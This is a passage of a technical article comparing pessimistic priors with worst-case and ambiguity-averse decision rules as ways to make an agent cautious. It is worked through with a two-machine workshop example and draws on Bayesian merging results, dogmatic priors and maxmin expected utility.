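# Caution in an Agent's Prior versus Caution in Its Decision Rule

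## Beliefs, decision rules and two ways to make an agent cautious

In decision theory, an agent is anything, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, that chooses between actions and receives a payoff that depends partly on its choice and partly on facts it does not fully know. A cautious agent passes up a promising action because the action might turn out badly. A designer can produce this behaviour by changing the agent's beliefs, so that it starts out treating bad possibilities as likely, or by keeping the beliefs and changing the rule the agent uses to choose, so that it judges every action by the worst result it considers possible. The two methods often lead the agent to refuse the same action, but they can lead to different choices once it receives evidence. It is also unclear whether training can produce the second kind of caution at all.

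### Hypotheses, priors and expected payoff

Suppose a workshop has two machines. The old one pays 1 each time the agent uses it. The new one pays 2 per use if it is sound. If it is faulty, each use has a 1 in 10 chance of costing 100 and otherwise pays 2, so that on average it loses money:

$$0.1 \times (-100) + 0.9 \times 2 = -8.2$$

The agent has two hypotheses, "the new machine is sound" and "the new machine is faulty", and cannot see which is true. A hypothesis is a complete account of how the world responds to the agent's actions. It gives the chance of every result but need not determine which result occurs. For example, if the machine is faulty, today's use may still go well, but the chance of an accident is 1 in 10. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, call such an account a world-model and let it depend on the whole history of actions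 and observations. A hypothesis can therefore also describe a machine that wears out, or one that fails only after a certain sequence of uses.

A Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis a probability. Its probabilities before it takes any evidence into account are its prior, and those afterwards are its posterior. The agent computes the posterior with Bayes' rule, multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability that hypothesis gave to the observations, then rescaling the results to sum to 1. One uneventful use of the new machine therefore lowers the probability of a fault only slightly, because a faulty machine also runs normally nine times in ten.

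An agent's decision rule is the procedure that turns its beliefs and payoffs into a choice. The standard rule is to take the action with the highest expected payoff. To compute an action's expected payoff, the agent multiplies the action's average payoff under each hypothesis by the probability of that hypothesis, then adds the results. A way of acting is Bayes-optimal for a given prior if it achieves the highest expected payoff under that prior. An agent with an unreasonable prior can therefore be Bayes-optimal and still do badly in its actual environment.

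Let *p* be the probability that the new machine is faulty. Its expected payoff for one use is

$$2(1-p) - 8.2p = 2 - 10.2p$$

The old machine pays 1 for certain, so an expected-value agent refuses the new one when *p* exceeds 1/10.2, or about 0.098. Suppose a designer believes the chance of a fault is 2 per cent but would prefer the agent to leave the new machine alone. At 2 per cent, the new machine's expected value is 1.796 and the agent will use it. If the designer installs a prior of 20 per cent instead, the expected value falls slightly below zero and the agent stays with the old machine. This prior is pessimistic because it gives bad hypotheses more probability than the designer thinks they deserve. The agent still chooses by expected value.

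The threshold of 0.098 holds for a single use. An agent that expects to return tomorrow has another reason to try the new machine, which is to learn about it. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) points out that Bayes-optimal agents weigh this kind of exploration against immediate payoff. Over many uses, such an agent would therefore accept a higher chance of a fault.

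### Choosing by the worst case

The other way to make an agent cautious starts from an uncertainty set, a collection of hypotheses (or of probability distributions over hypotheses) that the agent allows for without assigning them relative weights. Under the worst-case rule, also called maximin, the agent finds each action's lowest expected payoff across the set and picks the action whose lowest expected payoff is highest.

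Write *V(a, h)* for the average payoff of action *a* if hypothesis *h* is true, *w(h)* for the probability the agent gives to *h*, and *U* for the uncertainty set. The expected-value rule and the worst-case rule are then

$$\max_a \sum_h w(h)\,V(a,h) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_a \min_{h \in U} V(a,h)$$

Both formulas use the same payoffs, but the second takes a minimum where the first takes a weighted sum, so it has no weights. With "sound" and "faulty" both in the set, the agent values the new machine at −8.2 and the old one at 1, so it refuses the new machine. As long as "faulty" stayed in the set, the agent would still refuse if only one machine in a million were faulty, or if a sound machine had a payoff of a thousand per use.

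Economists know this rule mainly from Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986). Their decision maker has too little information to settle on one prior, so considers a set of priors possible and values each bet at its minimum expected utility over that set. They connect the idea to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in 1950 called the worst-case solution reasonable when a prior "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter".

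The worst-case rule makes the same choice whether the set contains bare hypotheses or every prior over them. If "sound" and "faulty" are replaced with every fault probability from 0 to 1, the new machine's lowest value is still −8.2, which it has when a fault is certain. *Robust Asset-Liability Management* (2023), a work on financial risk, gives the general argument that an average over hypotheses is never lower than the worst of them, so adding every possible mixture to the set doesn't change the worst-case choice. Shrinking the set can change it. If the agent admits only fault probabilities between 0.01 and 0.05, the new machine is worth at least 1.49, and the agent uses it. If the set contains only one prior, the worst-case rule gives the same choices as the expected-value rule, which is why *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) treats the Bayesian agent as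 the limiting case of the worst-case one.

| How the agent chooses | Old machine | New machine | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, fault probability 0.02 | 1 | 1.796 | New |
| Expected value, pessimistic prior of 0.2 | 1 | −0.04 | Old |
| Worst case over "sound" and "faulty" | 1 | −8.2 | Old |
| Worst case over fault probabilities 0.01 to 0.05 | 1 | 1.49 | New |

On the first day, the agent with the pessimistic prior and the agent that judges the machine by the worse of "sound" and "faulty" both avoid the new machine. The first avoids it because it thinks a fault is likely enough to make the machine's average payoff too low, and it would try the machine if it put the probability of a fault below 0.098. The second assigns no probability to a fault, and would try the machine only if "faulty" were removed from the set of possibilities it considers.

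The designer decides which hypotheses belong in the set and may simply list them. Cohen and Hutter instead build the set from the agent's own beliefs. Their agent adds hypotheses in order of posterior probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a fixed threshold. It then applies the worst-case rule to that set. If this agent has the designer's honest estimate of a 2 per cent chance of a fault and the threshold is 95 per cent, the set contains only "sound", and the agent uses the new machine. If the threshold is 99 per cent, the set must also include "faulty", and the agent refuses. The agent's belief is the same in both cases, and an expected-value agent with that belief would use the machine, so all the caution here comes from the rule. The prior still matters because it helps determine which hypotheses the rule covers, and a practical design may well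 combine the two kinds of caution.

### Ambiguity, and why risk aversion is something else

The case for discarding probabilities begins with situations in which nobody has a good one. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, describe John, a 70-year-old smoker who looks up his ten-year risk of heart disease on five online calculators and gets answers from 25 to 53 per cent. A strict Bayesian would have John settle on one number and act on it, and could cite Leonard Savage's 1954 proof that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain appealing axioms behaves as if maximising expected utility under some probability distribution. Gilboa and Marinacci reply that the axioms may convince John to have a prior but do not determine which one, and they doubt that it is rational to make weighty decisions on an arbitrarily chosen number. Their complaint seems fair, but it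 does not show that John should use the worst case in place of the missing number.

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known or calculable, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where they are neither. Economists now usually call this kind of uncertainty ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) also counts a prospect as ambiguous if its odds are only partly known, which fits John's case well. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for bets with known odds over bets with unknown odds, whichever outcome the bets pay on. Daniel Ellsberg's urn problems made this preference famous, and the worst-case rule over a set of priors is one way to model it.

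The new machine involves both risk and ambiguity. The risk is the 1 in 10 chance of an accident on each use if the machine is faulty. Whether it is faulty is ambiguous if the agent has no basis for assigning a probability to it.

Risk aversion is a dislike of spread in the outcomes when the odds are known, and it involves neither a gloomy prior nor an uncertainty set. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, write a simple version of it as the average payoff minus some multiple of the variance. Suppose the maker's records establish that exactly one new machine in twenty is faulty, and the agent gets one at random for a single use. The chance of losing 100 is then 0.5 per cent, the average payoff is 1.49, and the variance is about 51.8. An expected-value agent takes the new machine. So does a worst-case agent whose set contains only this one well-documented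 distribution. A risk-averse agent that deducts a hundredth of the variance values the new machine at 0.97 and keeps to the old one, although it has no doubts about the odds. (A designer who put "sound" and "faulty" into the worst-case agent's set as bare hypotheses would get a refusal from that agent too, at the price of ignoring the maker's records.)

Grau-Moya and colleagues make the same distinction using boxes of coloured marbles. In one case, the left box always pays 0, while the right box pays 0 on average but its payoff varies. A risk-averse agent takes the left box, and an agent averse only to ambiguity is indifferent. They then hide the payoffs of the marbles in the right box. The ambiguity-averse agent now takes the left box, while an expected-value agent whose prior treats −1, 0 and 1 as equally likely for each marble is indifferent.

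### Caution in a trained agent

A programmer who writes an agent by hand chooses between the two kinds of caution by coding either a weighted sum or a minimum. Nobody writes a neural network's decision rule directly, because the network acquires its behaviour through training.

Meta-training, the kind of training most relevant here, teaches one network to adapt to new tasks. Engineers repeatedly draw a task at random from a task distribution, let a network with memory act in it for a while, and adjust the network to increase its average reward across tasks. The memory lets the network use what happened early in a task in its later choices. Mikulik and colleagues, for example, trained networks on pairs of levers and drew new payout rates for every 20-step episode, so a good score required working out which lever was better and then pulling it.

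Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain that this procedure optimises an average over sampled tasks, which approximates the weighted sum in the expected-value formula. Tasks correspond to hypotheses and sampling frequencies to prior probabilities, so the task distribution acts as a prior. If engineers generate workshops in which one new machine in five is faulty, the network that scores best will act as though it entered each workshop with a fault probability of 0.2. Mikulik and colleagues found that their trained networks behaved almost exactly like Bayes-optimal agents. The match is exact only in an ideal limit. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, study networks trained to predict sequences from sampled tasks and stress that with finite data, limited capacity and imperfect optimisation, a real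 network only approximates the Bayesian answer.

Engineers can make an agent's prior more cautious by putting more bad tasks into the training distribution. Making its decision rule cautious is less straightforward, because training averages over sampled tasks and does not take a minimum over a set. Perhaps every habit that such training can instil amounts to expected-value choice under some prior, in which case a network that seems to fear the worst has only learned to expect faults from seeing many faulty machines. Or perhaps changing what the network experiences during training can give it a different rule, as Grau-Moya and colleagues set out to do. A refusal on the first day would not distinguish the two kinds of agent, since both refuse. A more informative test would be to let the agent watch somebody else use the new machine a few hundred times without an accident, and then offer it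 the choice again.

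## How evidence wears down a pessimistic prior, and when it cannot

Suppose an expected-value agent initially fears a fault in the new machine, then watches a colleague use it every day without an accident. The agent will eventually want to use the machine too. Stewart and Nielsen's *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence* describes the general form of this idea as a standard Bayesian reply to the complaint that priors are subjective. The reply is that people whose priors are similar enough, and who see the same growing body of evidence, end up agreeing. If that holds for pessimistic priors, the caution a designer puts into one is temporary. It does hold in the two-machine workshop, and we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how long the caution lasts.

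### Counting uneventful uses

The calculation is easiest with odds, meaning the probability of a fault divided by the probability that the machine is sound. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is a multiplication:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{probability of the observation if faulty}}{\text{probability of the observation if sound}}$$

Since a faulty machine runs normally nine times in ten and a sound one always does, each uneventful use multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.9. (One accident settles the matter the other way, since a sound machine never has one.)

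The agent's threshold for a single use, a fault probability of about 0.098, corresponds to odds of 1/9.2, or about 0.109. An agent that starts at 50 per cent has odds of 1. After 21 uneventful uses its odds are 0.1094, still slightly too high, and after 22 they are 0.0985, so it accepts. An agent that starts at 99 per cent has odds of 99 and accepts after 65 uses. Its starting odds are 99 times as high, yet it waits only about three times as long. For starting odds *O*, the number of uses *n* must satisfy

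$$n > \frac{\ln(9.2\,O)}{\ln(1/0.9)}$$

The wait grows with the logarithm of the starting odds, so multiplying those odds by ten adds about 22 uses, however high they were.

| Starting probability of a fault | Starting odds | Uneventful uses before the agent accepts | Chance that a faulty machine runs that long without an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 8 | 43% |
| 50% | 1 | 22 | 9.8% |
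| 99% | 99 | 65 | 0.11% |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 109 | 0.001% |
| 99.9999% | 999,999 | 153 | 0.00001% |

The delay helps the designer because a more pessimistic agent in effect requires a longer trial, which a faulty machine is less likely to pass. But a designer who wants the agent to keep refusing after 300 uneventful uses would have to start it with odds of nearly 6 trillion to one that the machine is faulty.

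The same logarithm appears in prediction. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, recall a result about Solomonoff's universal predictor, which gives every computer program some prior weight and shorter programs more of it. When a program generates the sequence, the number of mistakes the predictor makes is at most a fixed multiple of that program's length in bits, which is roughly the logarithm of one over the program's weight. The reason is easier to see in a simpler case, where every hypothesis predicts the next binary digit with certainty and the agent always makes the prediction that has more weight behind it. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The true hypothesis always survives, so even if it began with a millionth of the total weight, the agent can make at most 19 mistakes.

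### Merging of opinions

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known general result in 1962. Two observers watch the same endless sequence of observations. They start with different probability distributions, *P* and *Q*, over the whole sequence, and both update by Bayes' rule. The theorem measures their disagreement by the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event *A*:

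$$d(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

The condition is that *Q* gives zero probability to every event that *P* gives zero probability, which mathematicians call absolute continuity of *Q* with respect to *P*. When it holds, the gap between the observers' updated forecasts of the entire future shrinks to zero, with probability 1 according to *Q*. If the condition also holds in the other direction, both observers are certain that their forecasts will merge. Stewart and Nielsen add that Kalai and Lehrer later proved the condition necessary as well as sufficient.

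To apply this to a single agent, let *Q* be the true hypothesis and *P* the agent's average over all its hypotheses, weighted by its prior. If the prior gives the truth any positive probability, the condition holds and the agent's forecasts converge on the truth. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an essay on learning agents, calls this having a grain of truth. Evidence cannot raise a probability of zero, so an agent without a grain of truth has no such guarantee.

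The theorem's conclusion holds "according to *Q*", so if *Q* is only another observer's opinion, the theorem establishes what that observer should expect but doesn't settle what will happen. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) makes this point, noting that the result, under its Bayesian reading, concerns only a Bayesian's beliefs.

The theorem also doesn't say how quickly opinions converge. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture with simulations, follows two observers of a coin that lands heads 65 per cent of the time. The sceptic initially expects heads 11 per cent of the time, and the optimist 89 per cent. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by only about one percentage point, but their disagreement about the whole future has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23. Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't cover this example, because both observers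 spread their belief over a continuous range of possible biases and so give any exact bias zero probability. A different theorem explains why they converge.

In another of QuantEcon's simulations, the pairs whose beliefs merged most slowly, out of 80, were watching coins that landed heads less than 0.4 per cent of the time, where the optimist's prior was close to zero. The logarithmic wait in the workshop thus depends on its simple pair of hypotheses, and with other priors the wait can be much longer.

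For a cautious agent, the theorem's most important limit is that it concerns only the observations the agent actually receives. A person watching a coin sees the same tosses whatever they believe about it, but an agent's beliefs affect its actions, and its actions determine what it observes.

### Disasters that look like safety until they happen

Cohen and Hutter describe which hypotheses survive a long run of evidence. If the truth has positive prior probability, every rival hypothesis either comes to make the same predictions as the truth or loses its weight. The rivals that matter for safety are those that match the truth on everything observed so far and differ only about something that has not happened yet.

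Their proof about unprecedented events uses such a rival. They take the true hypothesis and make a copy that behaves identically until some event *E* occurs, after which the reward is zero forever. Until *E* occurs, the copy assigns the same probability as the original to each observation. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies their relative odds by 1 at each step, so the odds stay at their prior value.

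In the workshop, a hypothesis of this kind might be a dormant fault: the machine runs perfectly at normal speed but causes an accident costing 100 as soon as anyone runs it at full speed. Suppose the agent starts with 49 per cent on "sound", 49 per cent on "faulty" and 2 per cent on "dormant fault", and watches a long, uneventful run at normal speed. The ordinary fault fades away. The odds between "sound" and "dormant fault" remain 49 to 2, so the probability of a dormant fault rises from 2 per cent to 3.9 per cent, because the evidence has removed a competitor. If a sound machine pays 3 at full speed, the expected payoff of trying full speed is

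$$\frac{49}{51} \times 3 - \frac{2}{51} \times 100 \approx -1.04$$

The agent uses the machine at normal speed but refuses to use it at full speed. This caution comes entirely from the prior, and ten million more uses at normal speed would not remove it.

Uneventful use can reduce an agent's fear of a fault that appears at a set time, even when it cannot reduce the fear of a fault triggered by a particular action. Suppose the agent has a separate hypothesis for each use on which the machine might break down: the first, the second, and so on without end. Each uneventful use eliminates one of these hypotheses and leaves the odds between "sound" and each later breakdown unchanged. But the prior weights must add up to 1, so the total weight on later breakdowns shrinks towards zero, and the agent's fear fades. This argument relies on countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely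 many mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them happens. Stewart and Nielsen note that all the merging results they discuss presuppose this rule, although its place in a theory of rational belief is contentious.

The fading can be slow. Suppose the agent puts half its prior on "sound" and spreads the other half over dates, with the *k*-th use getting a share 1/(*k*(*k*+1)) of that half. After *n* uneventful uses, the chance that the next one brings the breakdown is 1/(*n*+2)². If a breakdown means a loss of a million, the agent will accept a single use only after 999 uneventful ones. With the same potential loss, an agent that starts at even odds on the ordinary 1-in-10 fault accepts after 110. The ordinary fault loses credibility quickly because every uneventful use is evidence against it, while a hypothesis that predicts a breakdown only on a distant date stays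 just as probable relative to "sound" until that date.

### Caution that prevents its own correction

Without the colleague who has been running the new machine so far, the agent can learn about that machine only by using it. The old machine gives a payoff of 1 whether the new one is sound or faulty, so a day spent on the old machine leaves the odds unchanged. An agent that starts at 20 per cent and considers only its next payoff will never use the new machine, and its estimate will stay at 20 per cent however long it works.

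An agent that plans ahead may decide to experiment. Its best experiment is to use the new machine until the first accident and then return to the old one for good. If the machine is sound, this gains 1 per use compared with staying on the old machine. If it is faulty, each use loses 9.2 on average by the same comparison, and the first accident comes after ten uses on average, so the expected loss is about 92. The experiment is therefore worth making if the number of uses the agent expects to have left exceeds roughly 92 times the odds of a fault. (For short horizons the requirement is a little lower, because the agent may run out of uses before an accident happens.)

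If the agent starts from 20 per cent, 21 remaining uses are enough to justify the experiment. If it starts from 99 per cent, it needs about 9,100, and from 99.99 per cent about 920,000. The number of remaining uses required grows in proportion to the odds, whereas the number of uses the agent would need to watch grows only with the logarithm of the odds. A moderately pessimistic agent that can watch a colleague will therefore change its mind within weeks, but on its own it may never have enough uses left to make the first trial worthwhile.

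AIXI, an idealised agent defined by Hutter, maximises expected future reward and gives positive prior probability to every environment a computer could simulate, so it has a grain of truth in any such environment. Leike and Hutter nevertheless construct what they call a dogmatic prior, under which AIXI sticks to almost any policy they choose.

They begin with a fixed policy π, which could be as pointless as always pulling the same lever, and an ordinary prior mixture of environments, ξ. From these they build a new environment, ν, which produces exactly the observations and rewards that ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, ν pays zero for ever. They then mix the two, giving nearly all the weight to ν. Scaled so that the weights add up to 1, the dogmatic prior is

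$$\xi' = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\,\nu + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\,\xi$$

where ε is a small positive number. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give every observation the same probability, so the two weights never change.

Leike and Hutter scale rewards so that the value of any future lies between 0 and 1. Departing from π is worth 0 if ν is right and at most 1 if ξ is right, so its expected value is at most ε/(1+ε), a little less than ε. Following π is worth whatever ξ predicts for it. If that is more than ε, the agent's only optimal action is the one π prescribes. With ε at 0.01, the agent will stay with a policy worth 0.02 even if another policy would earn the maximum of 1 at every step. It leaves only if the value it expects from following π falls to ε or lower.

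This behaviour is Bayes-optimal for the prior at every step, and the agent's forecasts are also good. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that a Bayesian agent with a grain of truth comes to estimate the value of its own policy correctly, but notes that this result does not extend to the value of actions the agent does not take. So even after merging of opinions has occurred, the dogmatic agent may predict the results of its dull routine perfectly and never see anything that would make it doubt its beliefs about the alternatives.

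The prior needed for this is less extreme than its effect suggests. With ε at 0.01, the ordinary mixture keeps about 1 per cent of the weight. A handicap of that size would cause only a handful of extra mistakes in a pure prediction problem, but it can be permanent for an agent that chooses what to observe. Leike and Hutter regard the construction as unnatural, and a designer is unlikely to write down a prior that threatens punishment for every departure from one arbitrary policy. But the lone agent in the workshop gets stuck in the same way under more ordinary assumptions, with a 20 per cent chance of a fault and a short horizon.

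In some environments, an agent can overcome a pessimistic prior. Leike and Hutter find that a Bayes-optimal agent eventually acts optimally if it can always return to any earlier situation and looks further and further ahead as time passes. Its mistakes are then temporary, and it has a growing future in which to use what it learns, so exploring eventually becomes worthwhile. The first condition fails when a machine can cause irreversible damage.

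Designers can also make the agent explore when its own expected-value calculation advises against it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. An agent that puts 99 per cent on a fault would draw the hypothesis that the machine is sound about once in a hundred times, and would then try the machine even if it were faulty. Leike and Hutter raise this objection to BayesExp, another exploring agent, which has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. They add that an agent can meet the usual long-run standard of success by walking into a trap, since no action available inside the trap would do better. Forced exploration therefore overrides justified caution as well as needless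 caution. Evidence from somebody else's actions spares the agent this risk, and Cohen and Hutter give their cautious agent a mentor for much the same reason.

### When yielding to evidence is a fault

If the new machine is sound, an agent that never yields loses 1 on every use for as long as it works. An agent that starts out 99 per cent sure the machine is faulty, and has a colleague to watch, loses 1 on only 65 uses. If the machine is faulty, yielding to evidence seldom leads the agent into error. Cohen and Hutter use a general inequality: if a hypothesis is true, the chance that its posterior probability ever falls to 1/*c* of its prior is at most 1/*c*. Bad luck is therefore unlikely to wear down a pessimistic prior about a real danger. In the workshop, the protection is better than the inequality guarantees, as the last column of the table shows.

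This assumes that the agent reads the evidence correctly. Suppose the colleague has been giving the machine only light work, and that a faulty machine has an accident once in a thousand light uses but once in ten ordinary ones. An agent that treats the light uses as ordinary ones multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.9 each time when it should multiply them by 0.999. If it starts at 99 per cent, after 65 uses it will put the chance of a fault at 9.5 per cent, when the correct figure is 98.9 per cent, and will accept the machine for ordinary work. An agent that read the record correctly would need 6,811 light uses before accepting.

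More pessimism does little to correct this error. Raising the starting probability from 99 to 99.99 per cent makes the agent wait for 44 more uses, and if those are light uses too, even a faulty machine has about a 96 per cent chance of getting through them. Because the wait grows only with the logarithm of the prior odds, a pessimistic prior causes little delay in a safe world and gives little protection against a misleading record. The record can be even more misleading if workshops that have accidents close down and only the survivors report. The agent would then see an uneventful history whether or not the machine was sound, so the right factor would be 1 and the history should not change the agent's odds.

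A prior can stay pessimistic despite an unrepresentative record if the designer builds the doubt into the hypotheses. The designer could give some weight to "safe under light work, dangerous under ordinary work". Light work would then not change the odds of that hypothesis against "sound", just as normal running did not change the odds of the dormant fault. This uses the dogmatic prior's mechanism sensibly, for one untested action instead of every departure from a policy. But the designer has to think of the action in advance, and the agent will keep refusing it, even if it is harmless, until somebody else tries it or the stakes change.

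## Worst-case and ambiguity-averse rules, and when a prior can imitate them

A designer who does not want an agent's caution to depend on the odds it assigns can change the agent's decision rule. The worst-case rule is the bluntest option, and statisticians and economists have proposed several milder ones. For a single decision, a pessimistic prior can usually imitate such a rule, but not when one agent has to make several decisions that depend on the same unknown fact.

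### Six rules for two machines

In the workshop, the old machine pays 1, and the new one averages 2 if it is sound and −8.2 if it is faulty. Wald's worst-case rule, maximin, keeps the agent on the old machine. Letting the agent randomise makes no difference. If it uses the new machine with probability *q*, it earns 1 + *q* on average if the machine is sound and 1 − 9.2*q* if it is faulty, and the lower of these is highest when *q* is zero.

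In 1951 Savage proposed comparing each action with what the agent could have had instead. An action's regret under a hypothesis is its shortfall from the best action available if that hypothesis is true. The minimax-regret rule picks the action whose largest regret is smallest:

$$\min_a \max_{h \in U} \left[\max_b V(b,h) - V(a,h)\right]$$

The old machine has a regret of 1 if the new one is sound and 0 if it is faulty. The new machine has regrets of 0 and 9.2 in the same two cases. An agent that minimises its largest regret and must choose one machine therefore chooses the old one. If the agent can randomise and chooses the new machine with probability *q*, its regret is 1 − *q* if the new machine is sound and 9.2*q* if it is faulty. Its largest regret is lowest when these are equal, which happens when *q* is 1/10.2, or about 0.098, and that regret is 0.902 instead of 1. The randomising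 agent therefore tries the new machine about one time in ten, while the worst-case agent never tries it.

An option's regret depends on the other options available. This can be awkward, because adding an option the agent would never take can change its choice. Suppose a third machine arrives in the same crate as the new one, so that both are sound or both are faulty. It pays 12 if sound and loses 100 on average if faulty. No cautious agent would use it, but its presence raises the regret in the sound case to 11 for the old machine and 10 for the new one. These are now their largest regrets, and the third machine's is 101. An agent that must commit to one machine therefore switches from the old one to the new one.

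Leonid Hurwicz suggested, also in 1951, that the agent weigh an action's best and worst results, with a fixed weight α on the best. The new machine is then worth 10.2α − 8.2, and the agent uses it if α exceeds 0.902. Here α acts like the probability that the machine is sound, but the remaining weight, 1 − α, always goes to whichever hypothesis is worst for the action under consideration. For an action that has a good result only if the machine is faulty, that weight would go to "sound".

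In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler published their rule, which ranks options by their lowest expected utility over a set of priors. With fault probabilities from 0.01 to 0.15, the new machine is worth 0.47 under this rule, and the agent stays with the old one. Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from conditions on preferences, as Savage had done for expected utility. Under the standard theory's independence condition, mixing two options with the same third option should not reverse an agent's preference between them. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option is worth the same whichever hypothesis is true. They add uncertainty aversion, under which an agent that is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. The reason is hedging, since one option may do well under a hypothesis where the other does badly. Given some routine requirements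 (a complete and transitive ranking, continuity, and a preference for options that are better under every hypothesis), an agent meets these conditions exactly when it ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of priors.

The size of that set is hard to interpret. An agent might have a wide set because it knows little, or because it knows a fair amount and strongly dislikes what it does not know. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, separate the two. Their agent has a set of candidate distributions π over the possible states *s*, and it also has a probability μ for each candidate. It computes an option's expected utility under each π, passes the result through an increasing function φ, and averages:

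$$V(f) = \sum_\pi \mu(\pi)\,\varphi\Big(\sum_s \pi(s)\,u(f(s))\Big)$$

Here *f*(*s*) is the result of option *f* in state *s*, and *u* gives that result's utility. The probabilities μ describe the agent's information, and the shape of φ describes its attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, the agent behaves like any expected-utility agent. If φ is concave, so that it flattens as expected utility rises, candidates that give the option low expected utility count for more than their probability alone would justify.

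Suppose the agent has the designer's honest estimate of a 2 per cent chance of a fault, and φ(*x*) = −e^(−*kx*), where a larger *k* means more ambiguity aversion. When *k* is 0.1, the new machine is worth as much to the agent as a certain 1.65. When *k* is 0.3, it is worth only 0.86, and the agent refuses it, although its estimate is still 2 per cent. The agent starts refusing when *k* reaches about 0.28. As *k* grows further, the machine's value falls towards −8.2, the worst-case figure. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji's April 2003 draft of the same paper accordingly treats the maxmin rule as an extreme case with infinite ambiguity aversion.

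Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, two economists concerned with policy models that might be slightly wrong, start from a single reference distribution *q* that the agent only partly trusts. The agent imagines an opponent who can replace *q* with any other distribution *p* to make things worse, but who pays a penalty for moving away from *q*. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, gives the formula as

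$$V(f) = \min_p \Big[\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s)) + \theta R(p\,\|\,q)\Big], \qquad R(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_s p(s)\ln\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

The quantity *R* is the relative entropy, which is zero when *p* equals *q* and grows as they diverge. When θ is high, every departure carries a large penalty, and the agent chooses almost as it would by expected value. As θ falls, its choices approach those of the worst-case rule. With a reference probability of 2 per cent for a fault, the new machine is worth 1.65 when θ is 10 and 0.86 when θ is 10/3. At the lower θ, the imagined opponent raises the probability of a fault to about 30 per cent. The old machine pays the same whether or not there is a fault, so when the agent evaluates it, the opponent has nothing to gain from changing the probability and leaves it at 2 per cent.

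| Rule and settings | Old machine | New machine | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin over "sound" and "faulty" | 1 | −8.2 | Old |
| Minimax regret, one machine only (lower is better) | 1 | 9.2 | Old |
| Minimax regret, randomising allowed | – | – | New with probability 0.098 |
| Hurwicz, half the weight on the best case | 1 | −3.1 | Old |
| Hurwicz, 0.95 on the best case | 1 | 1.49 | New |
| Maxmin expected utility, fault probability 0.01 to 0.15 | 1 | 0.47 | Old |
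| Smooth model, 2% chance of a fault, *k* = 0.1 | 1 | 1.65 | New |
| Smooth model, 2% chance of a fault, *k* = 0.3 | 1 | 0.86 | Old |
| Penalty for distance, 2% reference, θ = 10 | 1 | 1.65 | New |
| Penalty for distance, 2% reference, θ = 10/3 | 1 | 0.86 | Old |

The choice of rule matters only when the priors the agent takes seriously differ on which action is best. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, describes a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, with no probabilities available within that range. The regulation should go ahead under any of these rules, because even its lowest possible benefit exceeds its cost. The same holds for the new machine if its fault probability lies between 0.01 and 0.05.

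### Finding a prior behind a single choice

Two theorems support the sceptic. Both concern one decision problem at a time, with a fixed list of actions, hypotheses and payoffs. An action may be a whole plan that specifies what to do after each possible observation, so a single problem can be long and complicated.

John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem in 1928. Let σ be the agent's choice, which may be randomised, and *w* a prior over the hypotheses. Then

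$$\max_\sigma \min_w \sum_h w(h)\,V(\sigma,h) = \min_w \max_\sigma \sum_h w(h)\,V(\sigma,h)$$

On the left side of the equation, the agent chooses first, and an opponent then picks the prior that is worst for the agent. On the right, the opponent picks the prior first and the agent responds. Moving last gives neither of them an advantage here, although it usually would. The theorem requires either finitely many actions and hypotheses, or infinite sets of them that are suitably closed and bounded, with continuous payoffs. It also holds if the opponent must choose from a closed, convex set of priors, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule.

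A prior that solves the right-hand side is a least favourable prior, one under which the best policy's expected value is lowest. When the two sides are equal, the worst-case choice is also Bayes-optimal for a least favourable prior. In the workshop, the best expected value an agent can get with a fault probability of *p* is the larger of 1 and 2 − 10.2*p*. This falls to 1 when *p* reaches 1/10.2, or about 0.098, and stays there, so every fault probability from that level upwards is least favourable. An expected-value agent with a prior above that level uses the old machine, as the worst-case agent does.

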